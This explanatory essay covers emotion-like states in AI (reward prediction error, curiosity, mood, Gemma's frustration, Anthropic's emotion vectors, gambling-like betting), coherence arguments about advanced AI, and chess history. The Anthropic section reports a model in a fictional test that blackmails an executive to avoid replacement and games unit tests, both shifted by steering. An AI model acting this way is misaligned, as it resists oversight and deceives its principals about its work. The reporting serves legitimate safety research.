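If machines already have something like emotion, engineers may not need to build a substitute for it. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything, but researchers can look for an *emotion-like state*, an internal state that does part of what an emotion does, whether or not the system feels anything. Engineers deliberately built some of these states into learning programs, and others seem to have appeared in language models without anyone planning them.

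### Surprise, curiosity and mood in learning programs

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It keeps an estimate of the reward to expect and corrects it using the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward it got minus the reward it expected:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward − old expectation)

If a delivery robot expects a route to earn 10 points and it earns 16, the error is +6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot will expect 13 next time and choose the route more often. If the route earns 4 instead, the error is −6 and the robot will expect 7. These errors serve some of the same functions as pleasure and disappointment, and they also seem to matter to human happiness. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people played for money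 and rated how happy they were. Their happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won. The result held among 18,420 people who played on their phones.

A program that learns only from reward does badly when rewards are rare. A robot looking for a key in a building with 50 rooms gets no reward until it finds the key, so at first it wanders at random. Engineers can add a *curiosity bonus*, a small extra reward for seeing something the program could not predict. Each new room then earns the robot a small reward, which shrinks as the room becomes familiar, so the robot moves on to the next one. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI used a bonus of this kind to beat the average human score at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game on which earlier programs had scored poorly because its rewards are so far apart. But a robot rewarded for every failed prediction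 may stop exploring if it finds an untuned television, because the static is always unpredictable.

The third counterpart is mood. Eldar, Rutledge, Raymond Dolan and Yael Niv propose that mood is a running estimate of whether rewards are improving, and that it changes how good the next reward seems. An animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row is probably in a good season. Learning this separately for every tree would waste time. Its good mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is, so its expectations rise faster.

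A simplified version of the theory has three steps. First, the amount of fruit an animal perceives is the amount it finds plus its current mood. Second, its surprise is the perceived amount minus the amount it expected. Third, its expectation moves up by half the surprise, and its mood moves halfway toward the surprise. In the table, an animal that initially expects 10 fruits visits a new tree each day. The number of fruits it finds increases by 2 a day until day 5 and then stays at 20.

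| Day | Fruit found | Expected without mood | Expected with mood | Mood after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 14 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 18 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 20 | 18.1 | 22.0 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 20 | 19.0 | 23.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 20 | 19.5 | 24.3 | 0.6 |

On day 5 the moody animal expects 1.1 fruits too few, and the other animal expects 3.9 too few. Once the fruit stops increasing, the moody animal expects too many for several days, while its mood falls back towards zero. If the fruit had kept increasing by 2 a day, the mood would eventually have settled at 4, whether the trees held 20 fruits or 2,000, because this kind of mood depends on the change in rewards, not their size.

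Mood acts as a prediction that a trend will continue, so it misleads when there is no trend. Eldar and colleagues describe how mood can also reinforce itself. Someone in a bad mood perceives ordinary results as disappointing, which makes the mood worse. The researchers think this may contribute to depression and bipolar disorder.

Their theory concerns people and animals, but nothing in it requires a body. *Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders on social performance* gives simulated agents a mood that follows nearly the same rule, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly it changes. But a single number that shifts an estimate is very different from fear, which also changes what a person notices and does. These signals show that a machine can have some of the mechanisms of emotion and learn faster because of them, but not that it has the rest.

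### Panic and frustration in language models

Any emotion-like states in language models must come from training, since nobody programmed moods into them. The best-known reported example comes from a developer's online stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes it under the heading "Agent Panic". When the Pokémon in its team were low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape immediately. During these stretches it seemed to reason worse, and at times it stopped using its pathfinder, a tool that had been helping it through mazes. This happened often enough that people watching the stream noticed.

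Google measured how many hours and actions the model needed to reach each milestone in the game, and how it compared with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The report's only evidence about the panic is an observation it calls "qualitatively observable". Nobody counted the episodes or compared the model's error rate inside and outside them. The in-game team's health also runs low mostly in long, difficult dungeons, where the model might have made more mistakes anyway.

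Repetition could also explain the pattern. The system regularly replaced the record of recent play with a summary, and the report describes how a false statement in the summaries and goals could mislead the model for a long time. In one case, the model spent many hours looking for a cup of tea that exists only in a later version of the game. A sentence about the urgent need to escape might similarly keep the model from considering other options, even if it was in no state that should be called panic.

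Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured expressions of frustration or despair in nine language models. They gave the models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another language model then scored each reply for these expressions from 0 to 10. A second scoring model, given 260 of the replies, came within one point of the first on 78% of them.

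In eight-round conversations, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model, produced replies scoring 5 or more over 70% of the time. Its average score rose from 1.5 in the first round to 5.5 in the last, and its most extreme replies broke down into apologies and strings of sad faces. Google's Gemini models were also self-critical but stayed coherent. For every model from another company, including versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, fewer than 1% of replies scored 5 or more.

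Language models seem to pick up expressions of distress from frustrated people in their pretraining text, and each developer's fine-tuning then seems to strengthen or weaken the tendency, which would explain why some models show it more than others. Soligo and colleagues compared three open model families and found them about equally prone to distress before fine-tuning. When given a reply with a neutral opening to finish, Gemma introduced strong frustration in 2% of cases before fine-tuning and 6% after it. The fine-tuned Qwen and OLMo models never did.

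### Emotion concepts inside a Claude model

A model might write "I'm desperate" for many reasons, so its words are poor evidence of what is happening inside it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*.

Researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back in and recorded which of the model's artificial neurons became active. The typical pattern for each emotion is its *emotion vector*. To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional vocabulary, they used prompts in which a user said he had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and asked for advice. The prompts differed only in the dose.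 The higher the dose, the more active the "afraid" vector became just before the reply, and the less active the "calm" one.

The researchers also added vectors to the model's activity or subtracted them, which they call *steering*, to see what changed. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. In another experiment, the model had to write programs to requirements it could not meet without cheating. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, and adding it made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without doing the job. Adding "calm" made this less likely.

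Two of the results complicate the idea of simply turning emotions down. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because the model had lost a reason to hesitate, so a designer who removed nervousness to get clearer thinking would have made blackmail more likely in this case.

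Steering also showed that a model can be in an emotion-like state without expressing it in its text. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more often and wrote bursts of capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Google's observers could have missed cases like these if they had relied on panicky text to detect panic.

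Anthropic cautions that its experiments give no evidence that the model feels anything. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to write, not a lasting state, so they are closer to brief emotions than to the mood in Eldar's theory. When the model writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions. The blackmail results come from an unreleased version, and the released one rarely blackmails anyone. In a commentary, Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

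The method has worked elsewhere, at least for a simpler effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested three models that read both images and text. Adding a vector derived from pictures of one emotion made a model more likely to name that emotion and, on average, less likely to name others. Random vectors of the same size did not have this selective effect. But outside laboratories have yet to match Anthropic's evidence that the method can also affect a much more serious choice, whether to blackmail someone.

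### Anxious prompts and emotional appeals

Anyone can write an emotional prompt, even without the ability to steer a model's neurons. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) reports that six models scored comparably to people on a questionnaire psychiatrists use to measure anxiety. Prompts designed to cause anxiety raised these scores. They also increased prejudice, such as racism and ageism, on a standard test, and more anxious text produced more prejudice. This dose-response pattern is better evidence of an effect than a single comparison would be. However, the models date from 2023, and an anxious prompt changes the subject matter as well as the tone. The change in subject matter could by itself make a model's writing less careful.

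Emotional appeals became popular after another 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Its method, EmotionPrompt, adds a sentence to the question, for instance that the answer is very important to the user's career. The researchers reported significant improvements in performance and truthfulness. However, the best sentence on one set of tasks was not the best on another, and the gap between the best and the worst on the first set was only about 6%. Someone who tries enough sentences will find one that does well by chance.

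*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), a later and broader test, found that fixed emotional openings usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and that the direction varied with the task, the model and the emotion. It also cites evidence that emotional descriptions can make models punish unfair behaviour more harshly. The two findings are compatible because an emotional opening cannot give a model a fact it lacks, but it can more easily affect a judgment with no fixed answer, such as how severely to punish someone. If this explanation is right, the effect of emotion in a prompt resembles the human biases described earlier, which newer models tend to keep in matters of preference but lose in matters of fact.

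### Chasing losses

Gamblers who raise their bets to win back their losses are the standard example of emotion overriding calculation. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for this behavior with a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost an average of 10 cents on the dollar. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time, so the best strategy was to stop immediately.

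With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72%. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest rate, rising from 0.4% with fixed bets to 72.3%. After one loss, models that could choose their bets increased the share of their money that they bet by 58% on average. With fixed bets, the share rose by about 10%, but only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

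Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely whatever the motive, so the researchers compared models that had to bet a fixed amount every round with models that could bet any amount up to that limit. Averaged across three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when models could choose their bets, depending on the limit. A further experiment with LLaMA added one freedom at a time.

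| What LLaMA-3.1-8B could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing; every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet size, up to $70, for the whole game | 5% |
| A new bet size each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| A new bet size each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The harm came almost entirely from letting the model choose again after seeing the result. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed a much smaller effect in a similar comparison, from 1% to 15%. Many of its fixed-bet games ended before the model had placed any bet, so part of the difference is in how often it started gambling at all.

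Asking a model to set its own target also led to worse results. In a second game, where the model could choose among three losing investments or leave, setting a target roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19% to 36%. The model raised its target as it played in nearly half of these games. Telling it to maximise its final balance didn't help, but telling it to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in the slot-machine game.

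The pattern fits the clinical description of problem gambling, but Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for the behaviour and make no claim about craving. Loss-chasing doesn't require emotion, because a model that believed a win was due after several losses would bet the same way, and the models' written reasoning contained beliefs of this kind. In the two models whose internals they could examine, the researchers found a pattern that separated bold bets from cautious ones. Adding it raised the bets and removing it lowered them. Nobody has shown that this pattern resembles the vector for desperation or any other emotion. All six models were small and released in 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models that came closest to payoff-maximising choices in earlier tests might do better.

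### Whether imitation matters

A sceptic can accept all these results and say that the models are only imitating the frustrated people and losing gamblers in their training text, just as they pick up other human biases from it. Anthropic largely agrees about the origin, because it found that the emotion vectors come from pretraining. It compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's feelings shapes how he plays the part.

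The gambling study has some evidence against the simplest form of imitation, in which a model copies behavior from its prompt. Showing the models an example game in which the player kept raising his bets increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. The models may still have been imitating habits learned from millions of documents in training.

Whether a model has emotions or only imitates them is crucial to the question of whether it suffers, but matters much less to the claim that machines decide better because they have no emotions. Suppose a company uses a model to manage its investments, and the model bets more after each loss. The company loses the same money whether the model is desperate or playing a desperate character. If the imitation affects the model's decisions and not only its words, the model doesn't have the supposed advantage of having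 no emotions.

Whether these states are imitation might affect how easily developers can correct them. Some evidence suggests that a model can drop them like a role. When Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and didn't take puzzles personally, its average frustration in three-round conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more. Training worked better. They collected 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, each with one calm and one frustrated answer, and trained the model to prefer the calm one. Strongly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the change carried over to other kinds of question. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that the state itself had weakened, and not only the language. Anthropic worries that a model trained only to sound calm may learn to hide a state that still affects its choices.

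### Whether calmer models are more capable

No study described here shows that damping emotion-like states raises a model's general capability, even if those states do harm. Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning after its calming training, but Soligo and colleagues claim no general improvement.

The Gemma experiment could easily have missed a gain in capability. Many of the puzzles that frustrated Gemma had no solution, so a calmer model could not have solved more of them. Anthropic's programming tasks had the same problem, so adding "calm" could make the model more honest there but not more successful. Ordinary tests presumably don't involve repeated rejection of a model's answers, so they rarely produce the frustration that the training removed. A fairer test would use hard puzzles that have solutions, reject the model's first few wrong answers, and compare how often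 it eventually solves the puzzles before and after the training.

Gains of that narrower kind seem likely. A model that gives up, forgets a useful tool or bets its whole balance after a loss would do better at those tasks if it didn't. But the gain would depend on which state engineers reduced and how that state had affected the system's behavior. Reducing the "nervous" state made Claude more willing to blackmail, and a robot without its curiosity bonus would go back to searching for the key at random.

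## Whether more capable AI is more consistent

Engineers had to reduce Gemma's frustration, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced systems to correct such problems themselves, and so to become rational even if they do not start that way. If he is right, the human biases in language models are temporary, and the unbiased machines that some people expect to outperform humans will eventually exist.

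### Omohundro's argument

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) describes several "drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot that can change its own software. A better learning method would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. Accidentally changing its goal would hurt it in every later game, by its present standards, so it also has a reason to study itself carefully and specify its goal exactly. Omohundro expects the result to be an explicit utility function.

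The system would then look for inconsistencies in its own choices. In a conference talk from the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could travel in circles until her money ran out without ever being better off by her own standards. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses and profit from them, which is why he thinks markets and evolution make agents more rational over time. But markets and evolution only correct mistakes that somebody is already exploiting. An AI that could inspect its own design could remove weaknesses before anyone found them.

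Omohundro adds the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources. He also allows an exception, in which an agent may gain by changing its utility function to value revenge, even at its own expense, and letting its rivals see the change. This applies Frank's argument about anger to software.

### The money pump

Philosophers call a scheme that exploits circular preferences a *money pump*. Suppose a woman starts with A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any of them for one she prefers.

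| She holds | A trader offers | Total paid after she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | C for A and $1 | $1 |
| C | B for C and $1 | $2 |
| B | A for B and $1 | $3 |

She accepts each offer because she prefers what she gets. After three trades she has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

She might protect herself by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that these three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $2 poorer than if she stopped at C. She prefers C to A, so she refuses the second offer, having paid $1 for something she wanted. But in 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a trader who keeps returning after a refusal and can exploit even people who plan ahead.

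### Whether avoiding losses requires expected utility

Besides arguing that circular preferences lead to losses, Omohundro cites a theorem that, in his account, shows any agent is vulnerable to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems people cite for this claim do not establish it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, some utility function represents them. It doesn't show that an agent who violates those conditions will lose anything.

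One of the conditions is *completeness*, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat by the sea and a flat near her mother, and cannot say which she prefers. If the landlord cuts the rent on the sea flat from $1,000 to $900, she prefers it at the lower rent, but she still can't choose between it and the flat near her mother. No utility function fits these attitudes. If she were indifferent between the flat near her mother and the sea flat at either rent, the sea flat would have the same utility at both rents, yet she prefers the cheaper one.

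Someone might exploit her by getting her to swap the $900 sea flat for the one near her mother, and then swap that one for the $1,000 sea flat. She would have no objection to either swap, but she would end up paying $100 a month more for the same flat. Thornley answers that she can follow a simple rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and avoid the loss without having to decide which neighbourhood she prefers.

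The rule would even stop the money pump after one trade, because a woman who had given up A for C would refuse B, which she likes less than A. But it doesn't help if she is offered all three at once, because whichever she takes, she prefers one of the others. The case against circular preferences is therefore much stronger than the case against incomplete ones.

An objector in the discussion of Thornley's post replied that all theorems rest on assumptions, and that by Thornley's reasoning one could also say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition of "coherence theorem" from the people who used the argument, and that no existing theorem fits it. Much of this dispute is about what to call the theorems. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, avoids that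 question by stating the underlying claim more precisely, and argues that the claim is false in general.

Another post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, raises a more technical objection to Savage's version of the theory. In that version, when there are infinitely many possible states of the world, each state can have a probability of zero. If one bet then pays $1 less than another in one of those states and the same in all the others, the two have equal expected utility, so an agent who maximises expected utility could choose the worse bet. The loss is too unlikely to matter in practice, but it means that maximising expected utility does not guarantee that an agent avoids every inferior option.

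### What consistency would tell us

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that even a proof that AI systems will maximise expected utility would tell us little about what they will do. Someone who rides a sightseeing bus also ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks she has been exploited, because she wanted the ride. Similarly, one could say that the woman who trades in circles enjoys trading. One can always write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what an agent did and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

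*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to require a short description of the system's behavior. "It wants to win at chess" predicts thousands of a robot's moves in a few words, whereas a utility function fitted to a random player's moves would be as long as the list of moves. Katja Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her title states a weaker claim than Omohundro's, because a force can push a system towards pursuing particular outcomes without ever making it fully consistent.

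In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Riley Harris has summarised, the philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three claims and argues that all three are false. The first is that AI will avoid exploitation, the second is that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and the third is that we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Thornley's flat-hunter is a problem for the second claim, and Shah's point for the third.

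Omohundro's own condition about cost limits the first claim. Among 500 possible outcomes there are 500 × 499 × 498 / 6, or about 20.7 million, groups of three that might contain a circular preference. If checking each group cost a tenth of a cent, checking them all would cost about $20,700. An AI that expected to lose only a few dollars a year to traders who exploited its circular preferences would be irrational to pay for this. A well-designed system might sensibly leave some of its inconsistencies alone, just as a person might stop adjusting an estimate once the extra accuracy isn't worth the time.

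The economist Robin Hanson doubts for other reasons that intelligence will remove bias. His book *The Age of Em* criticises the idea that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he notes that people who expect this often cite human biases as a sign of how much room there is for improvement. He answers that many human "biases" are useful adaptations to a complicated social world, and that "we expect very smart AI to still display many biases". The passage lists fifteen points and does not defend this one. A commenter complained that Hanson's sources did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

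Another of the fifteen points may explain why. Hanson thinks brains are like cities and economies, in which overall design matters less than a huge amount of useful detail. If advanced AI is like this too, a system looking for its own biases would find no single part to correct.

### Preferences in larger models

Researchers can test whether more capable systems are more consistent without knowing how a system that rewrote itself would behave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, 18 of which were open, and asked each model which event it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and used the answers to estimate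 the probability that a model prefers one event to another.

They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the running total of the standard normal curve, and it turns a distance into a probability. If the parrot has an average of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time. If one set of averages and deviations predicts most of the choices, the preferences form something like a single ranking.

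Predictions of the models' choices became more accurate as models became larger and more capable. The larger models also answered more decisively and less often gave circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers about three outcomes would be circular 25% of the time, but for the largest models the probability was below 1%. Their preferences over lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. All these answers were about imagined events, and a model might choose differently when an action had consequences.

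Consistent preferences can still be bad. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference if asked directly, so its preferences can be consistent with one another and still contradict what it says about itself.

One result in the paper suggests that more capable models can be less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, and larger models generally fitted such a curve better than smaller ones did. The researchers stress that this curve puts considerable weight on the distant future, but it also makes an agent change its mind as time passes.

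| Choice | Value of the earlier $1,000 | Value of $1,050 a month later | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid now or in 1 month | $1,000 | $955 | the earlier sum |
| Paid in 12 or 13 months | $455 | $457 | the later sum |

Today she would pay up to $2 to swap the payment in 12 months for the one in 13. A year from now she would pay up to $45 to swap back, so a trader could take money from her with just two offers. Nobody ran this test on the models, and the curves describe choices the models made at one time. Still, the curves suggest that larger models become more open to this kind of exploitation while their rankings of events become more orderly. People discount the future in much the same way, so the result also fits the finding by Bini and colleagues that larger models have more humanlike preferences.

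Critics of such surveys point out that a language model's answers shift with the wording and order of a question. Mazeika and colleagues accept this and therefore combine answers across different presentations, but averaging can also hide an inconsistency. In the two bets discussed earlier, most models took a certain $500 gain but gambled to avoid a certain $500 loss. Such a model picks the certain option half of the time across the two wordings, so averaging makes it look indifferent. However, larger models moved away from even splits. If the order of the options had decided their answers, swapping it would have produced results close to 50%. This evidence covers the presentations that the researchers tried, but not other ways of describing the same event.

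### The "hot mess" conjecture

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed nearly the opposite, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He tested the idea with 15 people who did not know the hypothesis. Four listed 60 well-known AI models, animals, people and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, fixed set of goals explained their behaviour and how far they were from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Higher rankings for intelligence went with lower rankings for coherence, and this held separately for AI models, living things and organisations.

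The survey measures the opinions of 11 people. One commentator on the later research also argued that the question confused having many goals with undermining oneself, as someone does who keeps making and breaking the same resolution. A thermostat seems more coherent than Google because it has only one goal, but Google may simply have more goals and pursue them skilfully.

Even if the conjecture is true, less coherent agents might still be more effective. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 90% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 90, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies 40% of it coherently would have 400.

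### Systematic and random errors in language models

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that measured the errors of language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide each model's errors into bias and variance, as in the surveyor's case, and calculate

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The surveyor with a bias of 3 days and noise of 4 days scores 16/25, or 64%. The floor-area rule scores zero because it has no noise.

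The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on questions about AI safety and on 500 software repairs. Each model tried each item at least 30 times. On every task, error-incoherence was highest on the questions where models reasoned longest, or the repairs where they took the most steps. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

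Size had a less regular effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

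The team also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. The larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

Averaging helped, as it did with the surveyors. When the researchers combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But averaging cannot correct an action that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

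### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the blogger RobertM, objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the everyday meaning. Under the technical definition, a broken program that always prints "B" is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never makes a mistake can be extremely incoherent.

The measure can rise as a model improves, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model chooses between the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, each plotted on its own axis, and its error is the squared distance between its choice and the right answer.

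| Right answers in 100 tries | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

On a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals accuracy. The paper pools many questions and mainly uses a different measure of error, so its results may not follow this pattern exactly. But the larger Qwen3 models improved fastest on the hardest questions, where error-incoherence tended to rise, so some of the rise may reflect that improvement. This can't explain the result about length, because models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest.

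The length result has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

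In comments on RobertM's critique, one of the researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing term, and that they had measured only whether errors agree across attempts, not whether errors within a single attempt agree with each other. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of its three comparisons. Those two are the opinion survey and the small networks trained to imitate a simple program. The third, which used actual language models, had mixed results, so this is weak support for the claim that size itself makes models less consistent.

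Other commenters found the idea hard to reconcile with progress on long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In its figures from early 2026, this rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. Sohl-Dickstein replied that critics were confusing the total error with the share of it that is random. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake in 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%. The second model's total error is much lower, but its remaining mistakes may still differ from one attempt to the next.

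### Stable preferences and unpredictable mistakes

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices among outcomes, where no answer is correct, form one ranking. Their statistical model allows for random variation around that ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's mistakes vary randomly between attempts at questions that do have a correct answer. A model that plans conferences might prefer cheap venues however the client words the request, but still book a different wrong date on every attempt. Larger models seem to rank outcomes more consistently, but there is no good evidence that their mistakes on long, hard tasks become more predictable.

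Neither study tests Omohundro's mechanism, since none of the models inspected or rewrote itself. Developers corrected the models through training, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that developers try to reduce total error without paying much attention to how it divides into bias and variance. This is more like the market pressure Omohundro describes, which removes only the faults that somebody has noticed.

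Random errors can be exploited too. Suppose a shop's chatbot correctly refuses an improper refund 95% of the time. A customer who asks in 20 separate conversations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting the refund, even if the chatbot's preferences aren't circular. The shop could prevent this by giving the chatbot access to its earlier refusals, much as the woman looking for a flat protected herself by remembering what she had turned down.

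## Where superhuman performance comes from

Machines have beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker despite making unpredictable mistakes. A lack of emotion and bias may have helped them, but they could also calculate faster, remember more and practise on millions of games. The history of each game helps to separate these causes, because most winning systems had predecessors that also lacked emotion but lost.

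### Chess programs that lost

In the late 1950s Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote one of the first programs that could play a full game of chess. It considered seven plausible moves at each turn, looked two moves ahead for each side, took about eight minutes per move and lost to any competent player. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played about as well as an ordinary club member. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996, and a rebuilt version beat him by 3.5–2.5 a year later. None of these programs had nerves or pride, so the absence of those emotions cannot explain why the later programs played better.

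It could still explain part of the gap between a program and a person. In the second game of the 1997 match Kasparov resigned in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw, and he said after the match that he had lost his fighting spirit. To see how much this might matter, suppose that perfect calm would add 100 points to a champion's rating of 2,850. Chess ratings predict the share of points a player will win:

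expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Against a modern program rated 3,600, the champion would expect 1.3% of the points, and the calmer champion 2.3%. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison with people is rough.)

Faster search explains much of the early progress. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one half-move further multiplies the work by about 35. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, enough to search every line only about seven half-moves deep. Programs save work by dropping a move as soon as they find one reply that refutes it, without checking the others. In the best case this nearly doubles the depth, to about 13 half-moves.

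Better software explains much of the rest. Muehlhauser and Salamon report that Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, while Deep Junior played at a similar level in 2003 with 0.015 trillion, a hundredth as many. Deep Junior drew its match with Kasparov 3–3. The Deep Blue figure is an estimate, because special chess chips did most of its computing, but the gain would still be large if the figure were several times too high. Later, DeepMind's AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but its neural network was much better at judging which positions were worth examining.

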